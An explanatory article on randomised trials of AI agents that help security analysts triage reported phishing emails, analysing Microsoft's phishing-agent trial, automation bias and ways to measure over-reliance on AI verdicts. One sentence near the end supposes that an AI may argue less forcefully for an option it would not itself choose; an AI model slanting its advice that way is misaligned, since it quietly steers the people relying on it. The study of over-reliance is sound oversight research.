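# Randomised trials of AI agents that assist human analysts, and what they show about over-reliance on AI verdicts

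## What do analysts decide, and what does a trial of an AI assistant compare?

Analysts examine evidence and reach a verdict or a recommendation. Software companies now sell AI agents that carry out several steps of an investigation by themselves, then give the analyst a result, usually a verdict with reasons. Researchers have begun to test these agents in randomised trials, which assign analysts at random to work with or without the agent. The trials measure whether the agent makes analysts faster and more accurate. A few also look for over-reliance, which means following wrong AI advice when the analyst's own examination would have given the right answer.

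### One reported email

Some of this work is done by security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and handle alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual three tiers of analysts. The first tier does the initial sorting of alerts, called triage, the second investigates the alerts that the first passes up, and the third looks for intruders who have not triggered an alert.

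A first-tier analyst may review emails that employees have reported as phishing, a fraud in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password, a payment or a click. The analyst has to classify each email as malicious or not malicious. One email might look like a notice from DocuSign, a service for signing documents online, and press the employee to sign at once. The analyst checks the sender's address and where the link really leads. If the link goes to a domain unrelated to DocuSign, the choice is easy. A marketing newsletter is harder to classify when it comes from a company that has never written before and a domain with no known reputation, because those facts fit both a careful attacker and a small firm with a new mailing list. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reproduces examples like these two from a trial at Microsoft.

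Most reported emails are harmless, like the newsletter, because mail filters stop most attacks before anyone sees them and employees report whatever looks odd or annoys them. Hohayaty (2021), in *Automatically triage phish submissions in Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, mentions ordinary notifications, newsletters and spam, and says that more than 60% of the cases Microsoft's own SOC handled in 2020 were benign. The Microsoft blogger cristinadagamah (2025), in *Announcing Public Preview*, puts the benign share above 90% in most organisations. Both figures come from Microsoft, which sells software for handling these reports. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) gives a count from one large company, where 3,531 of 7,191 real reports over 15 months were benign, another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 18% or so were more serious. In Bono's random sample of 93 emails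 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 (12%) were malicious. These figures differ partly because one count treats spam as harmless and another treats it as a minor threat.

An analyst can make a false positive error, by calling a harmless email malicious, or a false negative error, by calling a malicious email harmless. A false positive makes someone investigate an attack that never happened, and may remove a legitimate message from inboxes. (Vendors also use "false positive" for an employee's report of an email that turns out to be harmless.) Even a correct dismissal is slow. Microsoft says that reviewing one reported email often takes over 25 minutes. In a survey summarised in Microsoft's *Using agentic AI to solve the core cybersecurity problem*, respondents said that 31% of phishing alerts get no investigation in a given week.

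A false negative lets an attack continue. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses for 2025 from business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier. That total includes cases that no analyst had a chance to stop, so it gives only a sense of scale. In his trial, Bono awarded four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for correctly identifying a harmless one, reasoning that misses cost much more than false alarms.

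### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose 100 reported emails arrive and 12 are malicious. The base rate, which is the share of cases in a queue that are truly malicious, is then 12%. An analyst working alone calls 20 emails malicious, and 9 of those 20 are malicious.

| | Analyst says malicious | Analyst says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 9 | 3 (false negatives) | 12 |
| Truly harmless | 11 (false positives) | 77 | 88 |
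| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly malicious: 9 of 20, or 0.45. Recall is the share of truly malicious cases that the analyst flags: 9 of 12, or 0.75. Either one is easy to push up at the expense of the other. An analyst who flagged all 100 emails would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.12. The F1 score therefore combines them in a harmonic mean,

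F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.56 for the analyst in the table and only 0.21 for the one who flags everything.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading in a queue like this. The analyst in the table gets 86 of 100 right, while someone who called every email harmless without opening any would get 88 right and miss every attack. F1 avoids this problem, but it gives a missed attack and a false alarm the same weight, which doesn't match a scoring rule that weights them four to one.

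Precision also depends on the mix of emails in the queue as much as on the analyst. The analyst in the table wrongly flags one harmless email in eight. If that rate and the recall stay fixed, precision rises to 0.60 when 20% of the emails are malicious and falls to about 0.06 when 1% are. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem for security alerts. When attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate detector overwhelms its users with false alarms. They cite one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to a real attack. A trial's precision figure therefore applies only to the mix of emails or alerts in that trial. In Bono's trial, 20% of the emails in the queues were malicious, compared with 12% in the sample they were drawn from.

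### What an agent adds to the queue

Microsoft documents a typical example, its Security Alert Triage Agent, which began as the Phishing Triage Agent. The agent starts automatically when an employee's report creates an alert. It analyses the text, opens files and links in a safe environment, examines screenshots and consults threat intelligence, according to Microsoft's earlier description of the phishing version. It then records a verdict with an explanation in ordinary language. It closes the case if it judges the report a false alarm, but leaves it open if it judges the email malicious, so that an analyst can review it and change the classification.

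An analyst using a chatbot picks an email, forms some impression of it and then asks about a detail. An agent can show its verdict before the analyst has looked at anything, and if the agent closes the case, the analyst may never look at it.

The agent can reorder the queue, supply verdicts, supply written reasons and close cases, and these need not have the same effect. Suppose it flags 12 of the 100 emails, of which 10 are attacks, and misses two other attacks. If it only reorders the queue, the analyst still reads everything but sees most of the attacks early. A verdict beside each email may save effort on the easy ones, but may also discourage a second look at the hard ones. Written reasons can direct the analyst to evidence worth checking, or make a wrong verdict look well researched. Automatic closing cuts the number of emails to read from 100 to 12, but it also removes the two missed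 attacks, so recall cannot exceed 10 in 12 however carefully the analyst reads the rest. Comparing only "agent" with "no agent" cannot separate these effects, which is why Bono included a third group that received the agent's ordering without being told about it.

### Why the comparison needs a lottery

The simplest way to judge an agent is to compare how long work took before and after a team adopted it, but other differences can affect the result. In the survey on Microsoft's page, which the research firm IDC carried out with Microsoft's sponsorship, early adopters reported that the time to triage a phishing alert fell from 30 minutes to 3. These teams chose the tool, presumably because they expected it to help, and they may also have changed their staff, filters or procedures over the same period. It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from cases that the agent closed alone. In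 Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts but still had to go through the whole queue finished about 11% sooner than analysts without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A randomised trial deals with the rival explanations by choosing at random who gets the agent. One group works with the agent, and the other, the control group, does the same task under the same conditions without it. At the outset, the groups differ only by chance, both in the traits the experimenters measured and in those nobody thought of. Statistical tests then estimate how large a difference chance could have produced. Chance differences can still be noticeable in groups of modest size. In Bono's trial, 16 of the 52 analysts in the control group had less than a year's experience, compared with 11 of the 56 in the group with full access to the agent, and he adjusted the accuracy results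 for experience.

An agreement rate, the share of the tool's verdicts that people accept, also doesn't show how carefully people check those verdicts. At the company studied in *Phishing in Organizations*, a second automatic filter sorted the reported emails, and human administrators made the decision in 689 cases. They overturned the filter 50 times, so they agreed with it in 93% of cases. They could have reached that rate by examining every email and finding the filter nearly always right, or by accepting most of its verdicts without checking. A higher rate can even be a worse sign. If a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, a perfect checker agrees with it 90 times, while a person who accepts every verdict without looking agrees 100 times.

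### Automation bias

An agreement rate hides the failure that psychologists call automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), drawing on earlier research, defines it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from the system, as when the phishing analyst confirms the agent's false alarm. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the analyst passes over an attack that the agent let through.

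The idea of over-reliance on automation comes from aviation. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for students without it, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation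 Bias* that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, which is a good reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how carefully they checked.

Clinical software shows the same pattern. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in nine scenarios, each containing one dangerous prescription. Without software alerts, the students missed the danger in 49% of scenarios. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8%. When the software failed to flag the danger and raised a false alarm about a safe drug instead, the students missed the danger in 78% of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64%. Throughout, they had a reference work and were told to check the alerts against it.

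The evidence on newer AI is still incomplete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools and that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It also reports that evidence from tasks involving generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Its main example is a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task, in which people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correction took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. The 2026 clinical review *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent generated text makes the bias stronger, but found no study that tested this directly.

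The results from Skitka's students also show why one overall score is not enough. Across all 100 events, the group with the aid gave more correct responses than the group without it (88.67 against 83.68), but the aided group did far worse on the six events that the aid failed to announce. Its overall score was still higher because the aid was usually right and six events have little effect on an average over 100.

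A trial of an AI agent has to test both whether analysts do better on average with the agent and whether they still catch its errors. The results can differ. Suppose an agent catches 11 of 12 attacks and an analyst alone catches 9. Rubber-stamping, which means approving the agent's verdicts without an examination that could overturn them, would then raise recall but leave nobody to notice the twelfth attack. To test whether analysts would notice it, experimenters need cases in which the agent is wrong, and they need to see how people without the agent handle the same cases. A good agent makes few mistakes. The one in Bono's trial made none on the 93 emails, so he had to create some.

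## How much did an AI agent help analysts sort reported phishing emails?

Bono reports that analysts in the Microsoft trial who had the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their own time as analysts without it, and that their F1 score was 77% higher. These figures assume a workflow in which the agent closes every email it judges harmless and people read only the flagged ones. Nobody in the trial worked that way, and Bono calculated the figures afterwards using data from analysts who had read every email. The results therefore depend on how he built the queues and on what the calculation leaves out.

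### The groups and the queues

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and assigned them at random to three groups. The 52 analysts in the Control group sorted a randomly ordered queue of emails and saw no mention of AI. The 56 in the Aware group received the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first. They saw the agent's verdict on the task screen and had its brief reasons in a text file. The 59 in the Blind group received their emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, reasons or any hint that an AI had arranged the queue.

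Each analyst classified 25 emails, one at a time, as malicious or not malicious. They could not answer "unsure" or return to an earlier email. For each email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the raw text of the message, a list of its links, pictures of the linked pages and cleaned copies of any attachments. With this evidence already collected, analysts needed only a little over two minutes per email, whereas manual triage can take 30 minutes, according to Microsoft. The trial therefore measured how well analysts judge evidence, but little of how they gather it.

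The emails came from the random sample of 93, which expert graders and security researchers had examined in depth, judging 11 to be malicious. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created seeded errors, which are wrong AI verdicts inserted on purpose. To make a false negative, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to harmless and replaced its reasons with those it had given for a similar harmless email. For instance, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the agent's explanation for a real one. He made false positives from harmless emails in the same way, and checked that the borrowed reasons didn't obviously contradict the email. This produced ten false negatives and five false positives.

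Each queue contained 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent classified four malicious and 19 harmless emails correctly. The other two were seeded errors, a malicious email marked harmless (a false negative) and a harmless email marked malicious (a false positive). Four of the agent's five flags were correct, and it caught four of the five attacks, so its precision and recall were both 0.8. According to Bono, this is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large random samples.

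Before they started, the Aware analysts learned that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. These rates matched their queue exactly, where the agent got four of five malicious verdicts and 19 of 20 harmless verdicts right. Bono gave them the rates so that the results would not depend on how much each newcomer already trusted the tool. His findings therefore apply to analysts who know roughly how often their agent is wrong.

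### Pay and exclusions

Bono weighted each malicious email four times as heavily as a harmless one, so the five malicious emails in a queue were worth 20 of the 40 points, the same as the 20 harmless ones. An analyst who called every email malicious, or every email harmless, would score 20. An Aware analyst who copied every one of the agent's verdicts would score 35.

Bono worked out each analyst's percentile for points and for speed, multiplied the two and paid by rank. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70 and the tenth after that $55. Everyone else who made an honest effort received $35, and those who didn't make an honest effort received $15 for turning up. Because the percentiles were multiplied, an analyst at the 70th percentile on both would outrank one at the 95th for speed and the 50th for points. Copying the agent is very fast and scores well, so the scheme gave Aware analysts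 a financial reason to copy it.

Bono also removed 13 responses (four in the Control group, three in the Aware group and six in the Blind group) that scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. He does not make clear whether the 167 analysts include them. When people are removed after random assignment, the remaining groups may differ for reasons other than chance, so Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, advises researchers to analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned. (This is Erland Axelsson, a medical researcher, not the Axelsson whom Ndichu and colleagues credit with the work on rare attacks.) Bono's rule is riskier than most because it depends on accuracy, one of the trial's outcomes. However, he removed similar numbers from the Control and Aware groups, and he reports that removing the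 responses did not affect his qualitative results.

### Results with and without automatic closing

In Microsoft's product, the agent automatically closes the emails it clears, so people review only the ones it flags. Bono calls this workflow the resolve-benign protocol. No group in his trial received only flagged emails. The Aware group reviewed all 25 emails, which also let him see how people handled the ones the agent had cleared. To estimate the protocol's results, he combined the Aware analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. If an analyst caught the seeded false negative later in the queue, he did not count it, because under the protocol that analyst would never have seen the email.

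This design is efficient, but it assumes that people treat a flagged email the same way in both settings. In the trial, analysts had 20 more emails to get through after the flagged ones. In a queue of only flagged emails, nearly everything is an attack, and analysts might start confirming flags faster, or might use the spare time to check each email more carefully. The trial has no data on either possibility.

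The agent barely changed the Aware analysts' output when they read the whole queue. They took 50.5 minutes, 11% less than the other group's 56.9, but a difference at least that large would occur almost half the time if the agent had no effect on speed (p = 0.47). (Bono's table labels its times as seconds, but the figures for single emails match the totals only if all the times are in minutes and the totals cover 25 emails.) His results for each type of email imply that both groups found about 4.1 of the five attacks on average, so the Aware group found roughly 1.1 times as many attacks per minute. The much larger factors that Bono publishes all depend on removing the harmless emails.

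### Attacks found per minute

Bono measures productivity as the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identify per minute of their time. For the Control group, this is

attacks per minute = (p × r) / (p × t_m + (1 − p) × t_h).

p is the share of emails that are malicious, r is the share of malicious emails that the analysts catch, and t_m and t_h are the average minutes they spend on a malicious email and on a harmless one. The top of the fraction is the chance that the next email is malicious and the analyst catches it. The bottom is the average time the next email takes.

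Under the resolve-benign protocol, the queue holds only flagged emails, and the formula for the Aware group becomes

attacks per minute = (π × a) / (π × t_TP + (1 − π) × t_FP),

where π is the agent's precision, a is the share of correctly flagged attacks that the analysts confirm, and t_TP and t_FP are the average minutes they spend on a correct flag and on a false one. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the productivity factor.

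In the 93-email sample, p is 11/93, or about 0.118. Control analysts spent 1.9 minutes on a malicious email and 2.4 on a harmless one, and they caught 82% of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged for the other groups. An average email therefore took 0.118 × 1.9 + 0.882 × 2.4 = 2.34 minutes and yielded 0.118 × 0.82 = 0.097 attacks. That is 0.041 attacks per minute, or one every 24 minutes. (Bono's accuracy table gives the Control group's recall as 0.79, which would make it one every 25 minutes.)

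The agent made no false positives on the sample, so π is 1 and the Aware group's rate is a / t_TP. These analysts confirmed 88% of the correctly flagged attacks, so a is 0.88. Bono does not report t_TP, the average time they spent on each of those attacks. If it equals the Aware group's average for all malicious emails, 2.8 minutes, the analysts find one attack every 3.2 minutes and the factor is 7.6. The published factor of 6.5 would fit if t_TP were about 3.3 minutes.

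Most of the factor comes from the time the Control group spent on harmless emails. If 100 reports arrive and 12 are attacks, Control analysts spend about 23 minutes on the attacks and 211 minutes on the 88 harmless emails, and they find about ten attacks in nearly four hours. Aware analysts who see only the 12 flagged emails find ten or eleven attacks in about 40 minutes, a reduction in reading time of more than 80%.

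The factor therefore depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Bono gives results for four scenarios. In each, the malicious share is either the sample's or a higher 20%, and the agent has either its perfect record or the 80% precision and recall that the seeded errors simulate. He calls the 80% accuracy assumption pessimistic.

| Malicious share | Agent's precision and recall | Productivity factor | Share of gain from closing harmless emails | Share from awareness of the agent |
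|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 | 87% | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 | 83% | 17% |

When 30% of the emails are malicious, the factor falls to between 2.0 and 2.6. But cristinadagamah puts the malicious share below 10% in most organisations. With the times and accuracy from the worked example, the factor would be nearly 8 at a 10% share and above 15 at 5%. Of the four published scenarios, the one with a factor of 5.0 is probably closest to Microsoft's own queue, because it combines the malicious share in the random sample with the accuracy that Microsoft measures on large samples.

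Neither formula includes the agent's recall, so the productivity factor can be high even when the agent misses many attacks. If the agent missed half the attacks at random, analysts would confirm half as many real attacks in half the time, and their rate per minute would stay about the same. If it flagged only the crudest attacks, the rate might even rise, since analysts could confirm those quickly.

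### The contribution of verdicts and reasons

To find out how much of the gain came from the verdicts and reasons, Bono ran the same calculation on the Blind group, keeping only its decisions on the flagged emails. On the 93-email sample, 83% of the gain came from closing the harmless emails, which the Blind group also benefited from, and 17% came from the Aware group's knowledge of the agent. If those shares refer to the improvement over the Control group, the Blind group's factor was about 5.6, compared with 6.5 for the Aware group.

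The Blind group is a better comparison for this purpose than the Control group because comparing Aware with Blind removes the effect of an email's position in the queue. If Control analysts had received only malicious emails and worked at their usual speed and accuracy, they would have found one every 2.3 minutes, an improvement by a factor of about 10. That is faster than the Aware group, which had more help. However, Control analysts met malicious emails throughout the queue, while the other two groups met most of theirs in the first five positions, when they were still getting used to the task. Aware analysts may also have examined flagged emails more thoroughly.

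Bono's trial cannot show whether the agent's explanations helped analysts beyond its one-word verdicts. The Aware group received both, along with figures on the agent's accuracy, and no group saw verdicts alone. In his summary, Bono still calls the explanations a significant driver of efficiency. He also doesn't report the Blind group's times or a margin of error for the split, so readers cannot check how reliable the 17% figure is.

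### What Microsoft made of the 6.5

Microsoft's announcements report the trial's rate per minute as a count. *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025), which announced the agent's general release, lists "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the early results. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) states that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. The trial's results rule this out, because control analysts caught about four in five of the malicious emails. Even an agent that caught every one could find only about 1.3 times as many. The 2026 post also introduces the agent's extension to identity and cloud alerts, which the trial did not cover.

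In March 2026 Microsoft repeated the figure and credited "independent randomized controlled studies". The analysts in Bono's trial were external, but Bono is a Principal Applied Researcher at Microsoft, according to his company profile, *James Bono*. Microsoft sells the agent, and Microsoft employees supplied the emails. Bono reports enough detail for readers to redo much of his arithmetic, including several figures that are less flattering than the headline. A repetition by researchers with no stake in the product would still be stronger evidence than a second trial by Microsoft.

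### Precision, recall and F1

Bono calculated accuracy under the resolve-benign protocol too, once with the agent's perfect record on the sample and once with the seeded errors.

| | Control | Aware, agent without errors | Aware, agent with seeded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Adjusted for the analysts' experience, F1 was 77% higher than in the Control group when the agent made no errors and 48% higher with the seeded errors. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

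Most of the improvement is in precision. More than half of the emails that Control analysts called malicious were harmless. Under the protocol, analysts with the agent could raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's. The agent raised none on the 93 emails, so these analysts' precision would have been 1.00 whatever they decided.

The precision figures for the Control group may be too high. Bono uses 0.42 in both scenarios, which assume that 12% of emails are malicious, but that figure comes from queues in which 20% were malicious. If Control analysts kept the same recall and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless emails, their precision at 12% would be about 0.28, and the agent's advantage in precision would be larger than the table shows.

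Bono does not compare the analysts with the agent working alone. With the seeded errors, the agent alone has a precision, a recall and an F1 score of 0.80. Adding an analyst to check its flags raises precision to 0.88 but lowers recall to 0.70, and F1 ends up slightly lower, at 0.77. The analysts threw out nearly half of the agent's false alarms, but they also threw out about one in eight of its correct flags. Under the trial's scoring rule, that exchange loses points, because a missed attack costs four times as much as a false alarm. (A person still has to respond to a confirmed attack, so the review has other uses.)

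### Did the agent cost any protection?

Bono writes that his results suggest "the agent's productivity gains imply no protection costs". The results for precision support this claim, but those for recall are much weaker evidence for it.

Recall rose from 0.79 to 0.88 when the agent made no errors. That scenario assumes the agent catches every attack, based on 11 malicious emails. An agent with a recall of 80% would catch all 11 about 9% of the time, and a perfect record on 11 emails is compatible with a miss rate as high as 24% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the agent's precision were also 80%, as Microsoft's internal measurements indicate, it would classify the whole sample without error only about 1% of the time. So the sample may have been unusually easy, or the agent may have been better than the internal measurements indicated. Bono still bases his headline figures on the perfect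 record, and even then the gain in recall is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

With the seeded errors, recall was 0.70, compared with 0.79 in the Control group. Under the resolve-benign protocol, analysts cannot catch an attack that the agent has closed, so combined recall is the agent's recall multiplied by the share of its correct flags that analysts confirm (0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70). If analysts still confirmed 88% of correct flags, the agent would need a recall of about 0.90 for combined recall to match the Control group's.

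After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the loss in recall at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). Recall may still have fallen, because, as Axelsson explains, a test can miss a real difference when the trial is too small. To show that a new method is no worse than an old one, researchers have to set the largest loss they would accept, then check that the confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, does not extend beyond it.

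Bono suggests such a margin in one of his research questions, which is whether recall stays within, for example, 3 percentage points of the manual result in either direction. His estimate of a 4-point loss falls outside that margin. He reports no confidence interval for recall, but the size of the loss and its p-value imply a 95% interval from roughly 16 points lower to 8 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with both a modest improvement and a loss about five times the margin. Even if the true difference were zero, the study would need about 15 times as many analysts for the interval to fit within the margin.

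The trial included only 11 malicious emails, so one unusually easy or difficult email can shift recall noticeably. More analysts would not fix this, since they would all judge the same 11 emails. Other companies also receive different kinds of phishing, so the results may not apply to them.

The adjustment for experience is also surprisingly large. Analysts with less than a year in the job had a recall 8 or 9 points higher than the others, and they made up 31% of the Control group but only 20% of the Aware group. That imbalance should change the comparison by about one point, but Bono's adjustment changes it by about five, from an unadjusted loss of 9 points to a loss of 4. Differences among the more experienced analysts may account for the rest, but he does not publish the full regression.

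The results also depend on how closely the seeded errors resemble real ones. The agent had classified the seeded emails correctly before Bono changed the verdicts, and its natural mistakes probably fall on harder cases. An attack that deceives the agent may also deceive many people. If so, Control analysts would miss a larger share of these attacks than of the seeded ones, and closing the emails automatically would reduce recall by less than the trial suggests. Bono took the reasons for the seeded false positives from other emails, whereas an agent that mistakes a newsletter for an attack will cite details from the newsletter itself. Analysts might find those reasons harder to dismiss, and precision would then fall below 0.88.

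## How can a trial tell rubber-stamping from justified agreement?

Analysts can agree with an agent at a high rate whether they check its verdicts carefully or not at all. Even a perfect checker agrees with a 95%-accurate agent 95% of the time. An analyst who ignores the agent and gets 90% of cases right, whether or not the agent is right, agrees with it 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86).

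People's decisions can match advice they never saw. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. A scoring formula produced a recommendation in all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it only in a randomly selected subset. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible. Only the difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) can be attributed to the advice.

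Override rates mislead in the same way, because a judge can override advice often and still be influenced by it. When the formula recommended cash bail and the judge saw the recommendation, the judge released the person anyway in 162 of 335 cases (48%). When the judge didn't see it, the judge released the person in 195 of 344 such cases (57%), so seeing the advice made overrides rarer.

### Following and rejecting advice

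Sorting decisions by whether the advice was right is a better start than counting agreements.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

A trial should report the two rows separately. Nearly all of a good agent's cases fall in the top row, so analysts who follow the agent blindly score well on any measure that pools the two.

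The table still counts errors that people would have made anyway as errors caused by the AI. An analyst who confirms a false alarm may have thought the email was malicious before seeing the AI's verdict. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They count over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and adopts it. Under-reliance is starting with the wrong answer, receiving right advice and keeping the wrong answer. They exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

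Two ratios follow from this:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always copies the AI's answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never changes their own answer scores 0 and 1.

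Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in the text. People mostly stuck to their first answers, including the wrong ones. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a change on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 72% without highlighting and 69% with it.

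Advice improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and the ratios also explain whether it does. The AI was right on half of the 16 reviews, and people who saw only its verdict got 55.5% of their first answers right. If they did equally well on both halves, each person received right advice on about 3.6 wrong answers and wrong advice on about 4.4 right answers. People corrected 30% of those wrong answers, gaining about 1.1 reviews, and abandoned 28% of those right answers, losing about 1.2. Their measured accuracy fell slightly, to 53.9%.

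### Asking for a first answer

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used this method, taking a first answer before showing the advice. A common summary is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It is easy to compute but counts good and bad switches together, so it should be reported with the two ratios.

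Asking for a first answer can also change how much people rely on the AI, because someone who has already worked through a case and committed to an answer is harder to sway than someone who sees the AI's verdict from the start. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it contributed to the low relative AI reliance in their own experiment. The effect may be small in some tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others on predicting re-arrest, in which some people saw the AI's prediction at once and others gave their own first. Fogliato and others found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, though Guo and colleagues question that reading. For an agent that posts its verdict before anyone opens the email, it is safer to assume that a first-answer trial understates over-reliance.

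Another reason for caution is that the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A novice's correct first answer is often a lucky guess, and replacing a guess with advice from a better judge is sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

### Seeded errors and a group without the AI

A trial can leave the analysts' job unchanged and use a control group to find out what would have happened without the agent's advice. One group works with the agent, the control group works without it, and both judge the same cases, including some where the agent is wrong. The difference between the groups' error rates on the cases where the agent is wrong is the harm done by its wrong verdicts.

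An agent's natural errors are usually too rare to show whether people are rubber-stamping its verdicts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items, even though the model's accuracy was just 69%. If an agent is right 95% of the time, such cases can make up at most 5% of the items. Experimenters therefore seed errors, as Bono did.

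Suppose analysts miss 20% of the seeded false negatives without the agent and 30% with it. The wrong verdict then misled 10 analysts in every 100. Since 80 of those 100 would have caught the attack alone, it misled one in eight of those who could be misled, a relative self-reliance of 0.875. This assumes that a wrong verdict never helps anyone reach the right answer by prompting them to look harder. The trial thus estimates the same quantity as the first-answer method without asking analysts to answer before seeing the verdict. However, it gives only an average and doesn't identify which analysts the agent misled, because nobody judges the same email both with and without it.

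Both groups have to receive the same cases. Otherwise, the group with the agent might have a higher miss rate only because its emails were harder. The seeded errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the agent's real ones.

### Numerical estimates

Some analysts give a number, such as how many accounts an intruder reached. For these tasks, researchers use the weight of advice, which, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), captures how far people move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale:

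weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst first says 40 accounts, the agent says 100 and the analyst settles on 70, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5.

Whether a weight of 0.5 is appropriate depends on how accurate the agent and the analyst are. If their errors are independent and have no consistent bias, the best weight for the agent is 0.8 when its typical error is half the analyst's, and 0.2 when it is twice the analyst's. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the people copy the agent and half ignore it has a mean weight of 0.5. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. For example, an analyst who says 98, hears 100 and then settles on 90 after finding new evidence has a weight of −4. The formula also requires a first estimate, and asking for one causes the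 same distortion as asking for a first verdict.

### When nobody knows the right answer

For many recommendations, nobody can say which answer is right, so experimenters cannot plant errors in the AI's advice. They can instead randomise which option the AI favours. If 65% of analysts choose option A when the AI argues for A, and 50% choose it when the AI argues for B, the flip rate is 15 percentage points. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method in a trial of analysts' judgment calls.

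The flip rate isolates the AI's influence because the side it favoured was chosen at random. It doesn't show whether people were wrong to be influenced, since an analyst who changes sides after checking a good argument counts the same as one who changes sides after reading only the conclusion. The AI may also write a weaker case for an option it would not have chosen itself, in which case the flip rate would understate how much its sincere advice sways people.

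In other work there is a right answer, but people learn it only for some decisions. If the Dane County judge demands bail, nobody finds out whether the person would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to deal with this, because it means that the cases with and without the recommendation contain the same share of people who would behave, apart from chance. So if the judge releases three more of these people without bail per 100 cases after seeing recommendations, the judge must have wrongly demanded bail from three fewer. This gives the change in false positives, even though the total in each group is unknown. Adding the change in false negatives gives the change in all errors. They found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

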